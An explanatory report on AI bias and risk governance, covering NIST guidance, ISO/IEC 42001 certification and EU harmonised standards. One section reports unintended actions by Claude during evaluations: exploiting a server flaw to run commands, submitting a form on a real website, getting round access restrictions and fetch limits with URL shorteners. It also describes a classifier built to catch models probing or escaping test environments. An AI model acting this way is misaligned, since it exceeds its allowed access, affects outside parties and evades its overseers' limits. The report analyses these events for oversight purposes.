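Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or from how a model processes data. An online questionnaire, for example, leaves out people who are rarely online, so a model trained on the answers may work badly for them.

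Human bias comes from mental shortcuts. NIST gives the example of authorities who know little about a person, use his neighbourhood to fill the gap, and so see him as a more likely suspect. Both developers and users take these shortcuts.

SP 1270 describes an advertising experiment that shows why the categories have to be considered together. Researchers placed an advertisement for careers in science and technology that they wanted women to see, but over 20% more men than women saw it. The placement algorithm was designed to keep costs down, and women cost more to reach because they make more decisions about household purchases. If it costs 10 cents to show the advertisement to a man and 15 cents to show it to a woman, $300 buys 3,000 views by men but only 2,000 by women. An inspector who read the code would have found a program that minimized the cost of views without considering sex. To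 foresee the result, the inspector would also have needed to know that advertisers pay more to reach women.

The categories can help developers find causes they might overlook, but they are too loose for an auditor to measure against. The care-management algorithm's use of cost as a stand-in for illness could count as statistical bias, because cost was a poor measure, or as systemic bias, because Black patients had less access to care. SP 1270 also divides the three categories into about 50 named biases, but its glossary defines "concept drift" and "emergent bias" in identical words, and does the same with "inherited bias" and "error propagation". Two careful auditors could therefore record the same fault under different names.

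### What the guidance recommends

The draft divided the life of an AI system into three stages: pre-design, design and development, and deployment. The final version adds testing and evaluation as a fourth, which continues throughout the other three.

Starting before design matters because some systems are not worth repairing. Schwartz and colleagues cite an investigation by the German broadcaster BR24 of software that claimed to judge job applicants' personalities from video. Applicants scored higher when they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. Even if a developer balanced the training data between men and women, the software could still score applicants on these irrelevant details. SP 1270 recommends rejecting systems built on pseudoscience rather than trying to fix them.

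Developers should ask whether a dataset suits their purpose, since teams tend to use whatever data is easy to get. Removing race from the data is not enough to prevent bias, and even a well-chosen dataset doesn't rule out harm, because "AI technologies can be perfectly accurate and still contribute to harmful outcomes".

SP 1270 advises testing under realistic conditions, reporting results separately for different groups and testing again after release. It also raises a legal problem that purely mathematical work on fairness can miss. Many methods of correcting a model use people's group membership, as Amsterdam's reweighting did. American law restricts treating individuals differently because of race or sex in areas such as lending and employment, so a company that corrects one kind of discrimination with these methods risks being accused of another.

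The section on human factors advises developers to consult the people a system may affect before deciding to build it, and to reassess its impact as it changes. It also says that relying on professionals further down the line to control an automated process "is not a viable approach". Apostol Vassilev, one of the authors, told FedScoop that nobody knew whether the biases of people and machines weaken or strengthen each other. Experiments on human oversight have since found examples of both.

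Finally, the governance section covers monitoring, appeals, written procedures and documentation. It recommends making a specific person responsible for managing bias and rewarding staff who reduce risks. A system needs monitoring after its release partly because customers may use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Several American cities used an algorithm meant only for a first screening as a full assessment of homeless people's need for housing, and its developers began to withdraw it.

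Some of this advice comes from banking, including "effective challenge", in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change them. Banks have a strong reason to do this properly because their supervisors examine how they manage the risks of their models, but a landlord who adopts the same practice usually has no such supervisor.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that zero risk of bias is impossible (the draft had only called it unlikely) and that none of the recommended practices, "individually or in concert", is a panacea. A company that follows every recommendation therefore has no basis for advertising its product as unbiased. A developer also needs to know when the remaining bias is low enough. SP 1270 says that before release a system should be within limits specified in advance, but the organisation itself sets those limits.

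### The risk framework, applied to a tenant-screening tool

In January 2023 NIST published version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers bias as well as risks such as security and privacy. According to the framework, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months. It adopted SP 1270's three categories of bias and its description of AI as socio-technical, and it organises risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

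Suppose a property company receives 40,000 rental applications a year. It buys a program that predicts how likely a landlord is to file to evict an applicant, and it rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off.

**Govern** covers responsibilities, training and culture. NIST asks organizations to document roles and have senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. The property company could make its head of lettings responsible for the program and put someone who has handled tenants' complaints on the team that reviews it.

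**Map** means describing the system's purpose, its setting and the people it affects. The company might notice a problem with the target at this stage. Suppose that in each of two districts, 10 of every 100 tenants fall behind with the rent. Landlords file for eviction against eight of them in the first district and four in the second. A program that predicts filings will rate tenants from the first district as twice as risky, although they pay just as reliably. As with arrest records in the COMPAS case, an accuracy test would not reveal this. After mapping, the company should have enough information to decide whether to go ahead. It might ask some applicants for a guarantor instead.

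**Measure** means testing. The company could draw 500 screening reports at random and compare them with court files. If 15 reports listed someone else's eviction case as the applicant's, the error rate would be 3%, affecting about 1,200 applicants a year. The company could also compare rejection rates between groups. It could not count how many rejected applicants would have paid their rent, because those applicants never moved in. The framework asks organisations to document risks they cannot measure, such as this one.

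**Manage** means deciding what to do about the results. The company has to choose which faults to fix first, how applicants can challenge a report, and what would make it switch the program off.

| Function | Evidence that an outsider could check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The name of the person responsible, training records | Whether that person would stop using a profitable tool |
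| Map | A written purpose, a list of the people affected | Whether a landlord should score applicants this way at all |
| Measure | The number of wrong reports in the sample, rejection rates for each group | Which groups to compare, and whether 3% is too many |
| Manage | Records of appeals and how long they took, a written rule for switching the program off | Whether the benefits justify the remaining harm |

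The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two landlords could both follow it while accepting very different error rates. One might accept wrong records in 5% of reports and the other in 0.5%. If each received 40,000 applications a year, the first would attach somebody else's eviction to 2,000 people and the second to 200.

The exercise can still be useful. The program in the example would have passed a standard that only tested accuracy, whereas a team that mapped it properly would have had to ask why landlords in one district file so often. But this works only if the team wants to know the answer. A less curious team could write "to identify high-risk applicants" under purpose and not investigate further.

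### ARIA: from testing models to testing use

To carry out the Measure function properly, organisations need methods for testing AI in use. In 2024 NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to develop such methods. ARIA tests an application at three levels. In model testing, evaluators check whether the application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it as they normally would, and evaluators study both its output and its effects on users.

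One task in the pilot, discussing television series without giving away the plot, shows how the levels differ. A chatbot might refuse to reveal who dies in the last episode and resist a red-teamer who pretends to be the scriptwriter. An ordinary viewer might then ask which actors appear in the next season and work out from the answer who survives. Testers at the first two levels would have missed this question because they were looking for rule-breaking.

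The NIST pilot is weak evidence about how well field tests would work for something like tenant screening, because NIST set it up mainly to try out its test environment and a spoiled ending is a very mild harm. Volunteers in a study also don't face the pressure a letting agent may face to fill empty flats by Friday. A closer test would plant incorrect eviction records among working agents' usual applications.

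NIST also continues to test models on their own, without users. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data make it harder for developers to train a model on the test questions. The results will help buyers compare models, but the Oxford study of medical chatbots found that a model's score alone can be a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it.

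### The order to revise the framework

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the framework, according to NIST's website. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "super intelligence", a term the agency now uses for AI in general. NIST's main topic page on AI is now also titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The emblem published with the draft still lists the same four functions.

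The Action Plan did not mention SP 1270, by Schwartz and colleagues. In May 2026 NIST's catalogue still listed it, with no notice of withdrawal. SP 1270 has a whole section on diversity, so companies could still find advice there that the government wanted removed from another NIST publication.

The order most clearly affects a category within Govern in version 1.0, where NIST asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they deal with AI risks. The order did not require NIST to drop bias testing, or to stop asking what a system is for and whom it affects.

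Supporters of the change can argue that the make-up of a company's workforce is politically disputed in the United States, so a measurement agency should stay out of it. They can even quote SP 1270, where Schwartz and colleagues write that using staff demographics to find problems in a company's culture "is not sufficient and may not be fair". The framework could ask for the relevant knowledge directly. A property company needs someone who understands how eviction records go wrong, and can look for one without counting anyone's race or sex.

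On misinformation, the Action Plan's main concern was free speech. If a government agency lists misinformation as a risk, developers may feel pressure to suppress lawful opinions. An organisation could still treat a chatbot's false statements as a problem of accuracy.

Opponents can point to research, cited in SP 1270, that found developers with similar backgrounds make similar misjudgements. A team may not know what knowledge it lacks, so it cannot simply recruit for it. Twitter, for example, found that its image-filtering AI disfavoured people with white hair and memes in non-Latin scripts. Someone who regularly read one of those scripts would have been more likely to test a meme written in it before release.

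Another objection is that the White House decided part of the outcome before public consultation on the new draft began, whereas version 1.0 was the result of long public consultation. If each new administration removes the subjects it dislikes, companies will have less reason to build their procedures around the framework.

The objection about process seems more serious than the loss of the diversity category, which was vague and could be satisfied with a statement on a company's website. Much more of the framework's value lies in the questions about purpose, affected people and whether to go ahead. Version 1.0 also asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and running their models. If NIST read the climate instruction broadly and removed that item, the framework would lose one of its easiest requests to check, since electricity use can be metered.

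Some socio-technical work has continued under the heading of security. In response to the Action Plan, NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants on handling AI systems that cause harm or come under attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on the results and lists future work on sharing incident information and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Schwartz and colleagues had recommended sharing information about bias incidents four years earlier, also citing cybersecurity as the model. It remains unclear whether bias will count as an incident, because security teams notice a break-in much sooner than a pattern in which applicants are offered housing.

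### Who uses it, and does it work?

The framework has influence beyond the companies that choose to use it. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI policies, describes it as voluntary, but some American states have attached legal advantages to using it.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected their own violations and otherwise followed the latest version of NIST's risk framework or a comparable one. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects some companies that discover a violation through an internal review, if they substantially comply with NIST's companion document on generative AI or another recognised framework.

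These laws give companies a much stronger reason to look for their own faults than New York's hiring law does. But a court would have to decide what it means to comply with guidance that lets each company set its own limits. In the tenant-screening example, the landlord that tolerates ten times as many wrong records might have an equally good defence. A law that refers to the latest version of the guidance also gives the federal government influence over state law, since NIST can change what a company must do to qualify for the defence by revising the guidance.

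Evidence that the guidance reduces harm is much harder to find. When SP 1270 appeared, Cynthia Khoo of the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology told FedScoop that it should be judged by whether it prevented harmful systems from being developed or used. Such cases are hard to count because companies seldom announce that they abandoned a product for fear of bias. NIST does not certify users of the framework, so a claim to follow it is usually the company's own. By contrast, outside auditors certify management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

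A researcher could still look for an effect by comparing landlords who adopted the framework with similar landlords who did not, checking samples of both groups' screening reports against court files a year later. Fewer errors among the adopters would be some evidence of an effect, although careful landlords might be the most likely to adopt the framework. Randomly assigning landlords to adopt it early or late would largely solve that problem.

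### Guidance that is hard to fail

The framework's defenders have good reasons for keeping it flexible. AI has changed so much since 2023 that a fixed list of tests written for the models of that time would now be badly out of date, but asking whom a wrong answer could hurt is just as relevant to an AI agent in 2026. Flexible guidance may also encourage candour. Some New York employers seem to have kept their audits private for fear of lawsuits, and a company has less reason to hide what it finds, at least internally, under a framework it cannot fail.

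A buyer or tenant learns very little from hearing that a company follows NIST's framework. Schwartz and colleagues compare the use of datasets to building codes, which apply general principles to the geography of each region. But a building code for a snowy region also sets how much weight a roof must bear, and an inspector can refuse to approve a house that falls short. NIST tells developers to consider the context in which a system will be used, but leaves them to set their own requirements and check whether they have met them.

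The framework allows for "profiles", versions adapted to a particular industry or use, so a housing regulator could add the missing numbers in a profile for tenant screening. It might require companies to check 500 reports a year and allow wrong records in no more than five of them, or 1%. The landlord with 15 wrong reports would clearly fail. A landlord with seven might only have been unlucky, since a company with a true error rate of exactly 1% would find seven or more in about a quarter of such samples. The regulator could ask the landlord with seven to check more reports before deciding.

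A number would not help with some entries in the right-hand column of the table. For example, a tenant may have won her eviction case because the landlord had filed it without good reason. The record of the filing is accurate, and may even help predict whether her next landlord will file. A legislature could still prohibit screening companies from using it. A developer following the framework is free to exclude the record, but has no obligation to consider doing so for long.

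## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, overlaps with much of NIST's risk framework, but a company that adopts it can hire an independent auditor to check its procedures and issue a certificate. The auditor examines the organisation around an AI system, where many of the faults in the earlier cases arose.

### What the standard requires

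According to ITU, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up roles, procedures for handling risk, and a routine for improving them at each stage of AI development. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide which claims to pay at once and which to investigate. Its senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Staff then assess the risks to the company's objectives, such as the risk of paying false claims.

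Organisations also have to assess the AI system's impact on individuals and society. For example, an insurance customer with a genuine but unusual claim might wait two months for the money to repair a flooded kitchen. An assessment of business risks could easily miss this harm, because the delay costs the insurer very little.

Next, the insurer chooses controls, the measures it will use to reduce these risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, including a way for staff to report concerns, records of where data came from, and logs of what a system did while in use. The insurer may leave out a control if it can justify doing so, and may add others.

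The insurer also has to check its own work. Suppose its internal auditors look at the last 40 updates to the claims system and find six that nobody tested before release. The company must test those six and also address the cause, perhaps by changing its software to block any untested update. A routine like this could have helped in some of the earlier cases. For example, a hospital that regularly reviewed its sepsis alert would have had a chance to notice that a better version had come out.

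Under ISO/IEC 42001, as under NIST's framework, the insurer sets its own limits on how many honest customers may wait and for how long.

Two companion standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on impact assessment, which ITU describes as an eight-step method. Following it makes the insurer less likely to overlook a group of customers, but the insurer's own staff still judge how serious a two-month delay is. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

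### From application to certificate

NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, has published a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), that reproduces clauses from ISO/IEC 42006 and from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Under these rules, the insurer's certification would go roughly as follows.

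The insurer first proposes a scope, meaning the activities, sites and AI systems the certificate will cover. It might include the chatbot that answers customers' questions but leave out the claims system. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers any outside services the system depends on. The insurer would therefore have to assess the risks of running its chatbot on another company's model. But the rules do not appear to require it to include the claims system.

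The insurer also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and its reasons for leaving any out. The auditors check these choices against the risk assessment. If the insurer has identified biased data as a risk but excluded the controls on data, the auditors should object.

Before the audit, the insurer must say whether any relevant information, including source code and raw data, is too sensitive to show the certifier. If the certifier cannot audit properly without it, the audit must wait until the insurer grants access.

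The audit has two stages. The auditors first read the documents and decide whether the insurer is ready. They then use interviews, observation and records to check whether staff follow the company's own policies and procedures.

Auditors can examine only a sample. Suppose the insurer has changed its AI systems 200 times and skipped the required impact assessment for 10 of those changes. An auditor who picked 10 changes at random would have a 59% chance of missing every omission. The rules require auditors to tell the client that relying on a sample introduces uncertainty.

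When auditors find that the insurer has not met a requirement, they record the evidence but are not allowed to suggest the cause or a solution, which the insurer must work out itself. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the insurer has corrected any major failure, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan for correction. People who did not carry out the audit make the final decision on certification.

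The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year, but this audit need not cover the whole management system. The certifier reviews the whole system before renewing the certificate.

### What a certificate attests

For example, the certification body A-LIGN issued a *Certificate of Registration* (2025) to Automation Anywhere, a Californian software company. Its scope covers all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, including those that use other companies' language models. It lists the departments involved, from engineering to human resources. The certificate identifies the statement of applicability as version 1.2 but does not reproduce it, so a customer would have to ask which controls the company had left out.

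According to the small print, the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, though a buyer could easily mistake it for approval of the products. The company also may not put the certificate number or the certifier's mark on its products, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to make clear that it does not authorise such labelling.

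The certificate means that A-LIGN found, from a sample of evidence, that Automation Anywhere had a management system meeting ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope. It does not show that any model is accurate or treats different groups equally, that the company should use AI for a particular purpose, or that the company obeys the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and the EU is preparing a separate quality-management standard for its AI Act. If the developer of COMPAS had held such a certificate, a judge would have learned nothing from it about the tool's false positive rate.

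Companies' own descriptions can obscure the difference between certifying a management system and testing a product. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a web page offering its certification documents, names the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI in its title. This is a reasonable way to identify the products the management system covers, but a buyer comparing Agentforce with a rival product might think Agentforce itself had been tested and found safe.

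### Auditors and the clients who pay them

ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Someone who spent that one year on photo-sorting software could join the audit of a company that runs thousands of AI agents, although the team as a whole must have the knowledge the audit requires and can bring in technical experts.

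Certifiers may not carry out their clients' internal audits or sell them advice on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. These rules prevent a certifier from assessing its own work, but the client still pays the certifier and can approach another if it finds the first too strict.

Certifiers must look for pressures on their judgement and consult outsiders about them. Schellman, an American certifier, has appointed an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality. A committee can spot an auditor who used to advise the client, but the certifier still depends on its clients for income.

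An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this dependence matters. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some factories to a different arrangement, in which the researchers picked the auditor at random, paid the auditor from a central fund and had some of the readings checked again. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

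The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI policy, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney. Still, an accreditation body could choose some certified companies at random, send a second team to examine the same records and compare the findings. A certifier that repeatedly missed what the second team found would have a reason to improve.

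### The breast implants that passed through a certified factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants under a quality system approved by TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. PIP secretly filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

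TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always after giving notice. PIP's founder told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. A German patient who sued the certifier argued that it could have uncovered the fraud by looking at delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that they did have to act if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements.

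People often cite the PIP implant case as a warning against trusting paperwork, but it also supports technical testing. A laboratory could have bought a few implants from hospitals and found the fault with an ordinary test of the gel, even while the factory's procedures looked sound on paper. An audit of an organisation therefore cannot replace tests of its products.

An AI company could deceive an auditor in a similar way, for example by presenting test results for one model while customers were using another. An auditor could guard against this by checking which model answers customers' requests. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires audit teams to be able to trace serious incidents to the part of the management system involved. The teams could start from customers' complaints, which the company cannot rewrite as easily as its own procedures.

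Surprise visits would help too. EU law requires them at least once every five years for makers of higher-risk medical devices. Auditors normally agree the dates of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with the client, although certifiers may visit at short notice or unannounced to investigate complaints or respond to changes.

One fraud cannot show how often certification fails, because companies that follow their procedures rarely make the news.

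### Do management systems improve results?

Kroll and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, where people carry out risk management for its own sake and it no longer reduces risk. The insurer might fill in its impact assessment the week before the auditor arrives, months after the system went live. The assessment might be accurate, but nobody would have used it to make decisions.

Yet several remedies that Kroll and colleagues recommend resemble parts of a management system. They want senior staff responsible for safety, traceable processes, and critical reviews after near misses. They also want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. An auditor can check that a company has a way for such people to report concerns, but will find it much harder to check whether managers listen.

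Studies of older management-system standards give some reason for optimism. In a 2010 paper, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

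The business results may be weak evidence of quality, since many large buyers require ISO 9001 from suppliers. A company could grow faster because the certificate brought it customers, even if nothing changed on the factory floor. The injury results are more relevant to AI, and they are modest.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, at more than 3,000 American industrial sites. They reported in 2005 that certified sites had reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for each site's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law.

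Both studies had to account for companies choosing whether to seek certification. Suppose there are 100 careful companies with 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 100 careless ones of the same size with 4. If 80 of the careful companies and 20 of the careless ones get certified, the certified group will average 2.4 injuries and the uncertified group 3.6. Certified companies would have a third fewer injuries even if certification had no effect.

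Comparing changes over time, as these researchers did, removes differences that were there from the start. It does not rule out that a company hired a better safety manager who then both reduced injuries and applied for the certificate. In that case, the certificate would still help buyers identify safer companies, but a government that made certification compulsory might achieve nothing by forcing careless companies to get certified.

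It is risky to assume that ISO/IEC 42001 has similar effects. A factory can count injuries and measure its emissions, and American law makes many factories report them. Few companies have to publish how many people their AI systems wrongly turned away, so researchers would struggle to compare certified companies with others. A company may not know the figure itself. The insurer would notice that it had paid false claims sooner than it would notice that honest customers had given up waiting.

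Process standards, like NIST's flexible guidance, at least go out of date more slowly than fixed tests. That matters because, as ITU reports, a traditional standard often takes 18 to 36 months to get from proposal to publication, too long to keep up with AI agents. A requirement to reassess risks after a major change would still apply to a new kind of agent, but someone at the company has to recognise the new risk.

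### Anthropic's certificate and its October 2026 report

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January that Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The company said the certificate independently validated its framework for managing risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements.

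In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour that the company had not intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites run by American federal, state or local agencies.

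Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but withholding the names makes the company's judgement difficult for outsiders to check.

Whether the certificate covers these activities depends on its scope, which is not given in Anthropic's announcement or in the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025). An Anthropic help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the company's programming interface, lists the certificate among Anthropic's credentials but does not state its scope. If the certificate covers only commercial services, Schellman may never have had to examine how Anthropic runs its evaluations.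 If it also covers the development and testing of models, the events fall within the certified system. Anthropic's announcement directs readers to its Trust Center for the certificate, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 normally requires a certifier to disclose a client's scope to anyone who asks.

Even if the events fall within the certificate's scope, they do not show that Schellman was wrong to issue it. Companies with a working management system still have incidents, and the system is supposed to help them find the causes and prevent a recurrence. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. The public record does not show whether Anthropic made that decision because of its management system.

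The cases also show that testing can itself be a risk, which a simple requirement to "test the system" would not cover. Developers run evaluations to find bad behaviour before it affects customers, but a model with access to the live internet can affect strangers during the evaluation. A risk assessment should therefore cover the tests as well as the finished product. A technical standard could help by specifying how to isolate a model during testing and how to check that the isolation works.

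Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent evaluations and found faulty settings that models had exploited, though none led to a breach of outside systems.

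At the next surveillance audit, if the scope includes evaluations, Schellman could ask who approved live web access and whether the risk assessment mentioned it. It could also ask Anthropic to show that the new controls work, for example by staging a harmless escape attempt. The public would not see the answers unless Anthropic agreed, because the certifier must keep its findings confidential.

Under the certification rules, a certifier must suspend a certificate if the management system persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements. An incident does not trigger suspension by itself, so a company could have several a year and remain certified if it investigated each one and corrected the cause. A customer who wants to know how often a model works around restrictions would need incident figures or a test of the model.

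## The EU's harmonised standards: private rules with legal effect

A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 cannot use the certificate to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission considered the standard for the Act's quality-management requirement and found it unsuitable, citing basic differences in what "risk" means and what the management system is for. A company using ISO/IEC 42001 starts with risks to its own objectives, whereas the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

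The Commission instead asked for new European standards, called harmonised standards. Private organisations write them, and companies don't have to follow them, but a company that does is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

### From a legal duty to a presumption

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, but most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, credit, education and welfare. The Act sets out the results these duties require but leaves the methods open. For example, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants must look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and correct them, but the Act does not specify how to measure bias or how much is acceptable.

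The Commission's account and that of Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe how a standard fills in such details:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. It first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, before lawmakers had adopted the Act, and revised the request in 2025.
2. Experts write a draft in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC founded in June 2021. An annex matches the draft's clauses to articles of the law.
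3. The public can comment on the draft. National standards bodies then vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the law and its own request. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
5. From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity.

Drafters choose their verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. A provider can ignore the recommendations and still claim the presumption of conformity.

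For most high-risk uses, the provider also checks its own product. It prepares the technical file, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which lets it sell the product throughout the EU. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Gornet and Maxwell explain that even for these systems, a provider that applies harmonised standards can choose to assess itself.

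Buyers often take the CE mark for official approval, but no government agency need have seen the product. The PIP breast implants carried one.

### Why a voluntary standard is hard to avoid

Suppose two companies sell programs that rank job applicants. One follows a cited standard on bias and keeps the records it requires, while the other uses its own method, which may be better. If an authority asks questions, the first company is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but the second must prove that its method satisfies the Act. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, whom Gornet and Maxwell cite, considered relying on one's own method a commercial risk that no manufacturer would take.

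In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. A builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked how to interpret the European standard for such stone, and the Court of Justice held that it had the power to answer because the standard was part of EU law.

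In the same judgment, the court held that the standard did not bind Irish judges in deciding how to establish whether the stone met the contract's terms. The dispute was about a sale, not discrimination, so it is only a rough guide to AI. But it suggests that a company that followed a standard may still lose in court to someone its product has harmed.

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, that were available only for a fee. The Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests, and a lower court agreed in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision, reasoning that people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. The judgment left it unclear whether the EU must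 publish every harmonised standard or only provide copies on request.

Elected politicians have little control over the text of these standards. The European Parliament and national governments can formally object once the Commission has cited a standard, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if it was properly developed and fits the law.

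### Ten subjects, one cited standard

The Commission's original request covered ten subjects. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the first standard reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 and that others are still in development.

| Subject | A question the standard might answer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
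| Risk management | How should a provider search for possible harms? | In development |
| Data, including bias | Which groups should a bias test compare? | Bias draft opened for public comment in October 2026 |
| Record-keeping | What must a log record about each result? | In development |
| Transparency | What must the provider tell the deployer about the system's limits? | In development |
| Human oversight | How can a person notice and stop a wrong result? | In development |
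| Accuracy | Which measure of accuracy suits the system? | In development |
| Robustness | How far may results change when the input contains errors? | In development |
| Cybersecurity | How should a provider test for tampering with training data? | In development |
| Quality management | Who must approve a change to the system? | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | What evidence should an assessor examine? | In development |

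A provider that follows the quality-management standard is presumed to comply with the rules on how it runs its company, but not with those on bias in its product.

The bias draft, prEN 18283, is more demanding than its international predecessors in some ways. A provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it must choose a fairness metric, justify the choice and set the largest acceptable error before testing. It then records the results in a "bias profile" in the product's technical documentation. According to Napolitano, the draft also acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every metric at once, which is the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute.

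The draft puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a developer decides that its hiring program may wrongly reject qualified women at a rate up to five percentage points higher than qualified men. In a test on 200 qualified people of each sex, the program wrongly rejects 10% of the men and 13% of the women. This three-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the program would pass if it were presumed fair until shown otherwise. But at the usual 95% confidence level, the true gap could be as large as eight points, so the program fails if the developer has to show that the gap is below five. With the same percentages among 2,000 people of each sex, the upper limit would be 4.7 points and the program would pass. Developers therefore gain nothing by testing on too few people.

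However, the developer still chooses the five points. The draft also requires testing only for the data and the system's output, and recommends it for real-world outcomes. A developer would have to check which applicants the program recommends, but not whom recruiters then invite to an interview. An output test would therefore miss any bias that recruiters add, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

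Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard for human oversight should require an interface that lets operators inspect the main variables behind a result, override it and record their decision. These features are useful, but the experiments on AI in use found that people often handle both good and bad advice poorly for reasons that have little to do with the interface.

The Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist. Under it, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. On a strict reading, a standard could require a sepsis alert to display its reasons, but could not require a hospital to have enough nurses to respond. Tests should also be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

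A standard could still make a product test reflect working conditions by requiring the developer to plant errors among the alerts that nurses handle on a normal shift. The hospital would then know what staffing the test result depended on, but the standard would not require it to hire anyone.

### Who should decide how much unfairness is too much?

Gornet and Maxwell would give standards a large but limited role. A standard can define fairness metrics, specify how to calculate them, and set out what a risk or impact assessment should contain. It can also require providers to report scores in a form that buyers can compare. In their view, standards should not be used to choose the right definition of fairness for a particular use, set an acceptable level of unfairness, or decide how much accuracy to give up for a fairer result.

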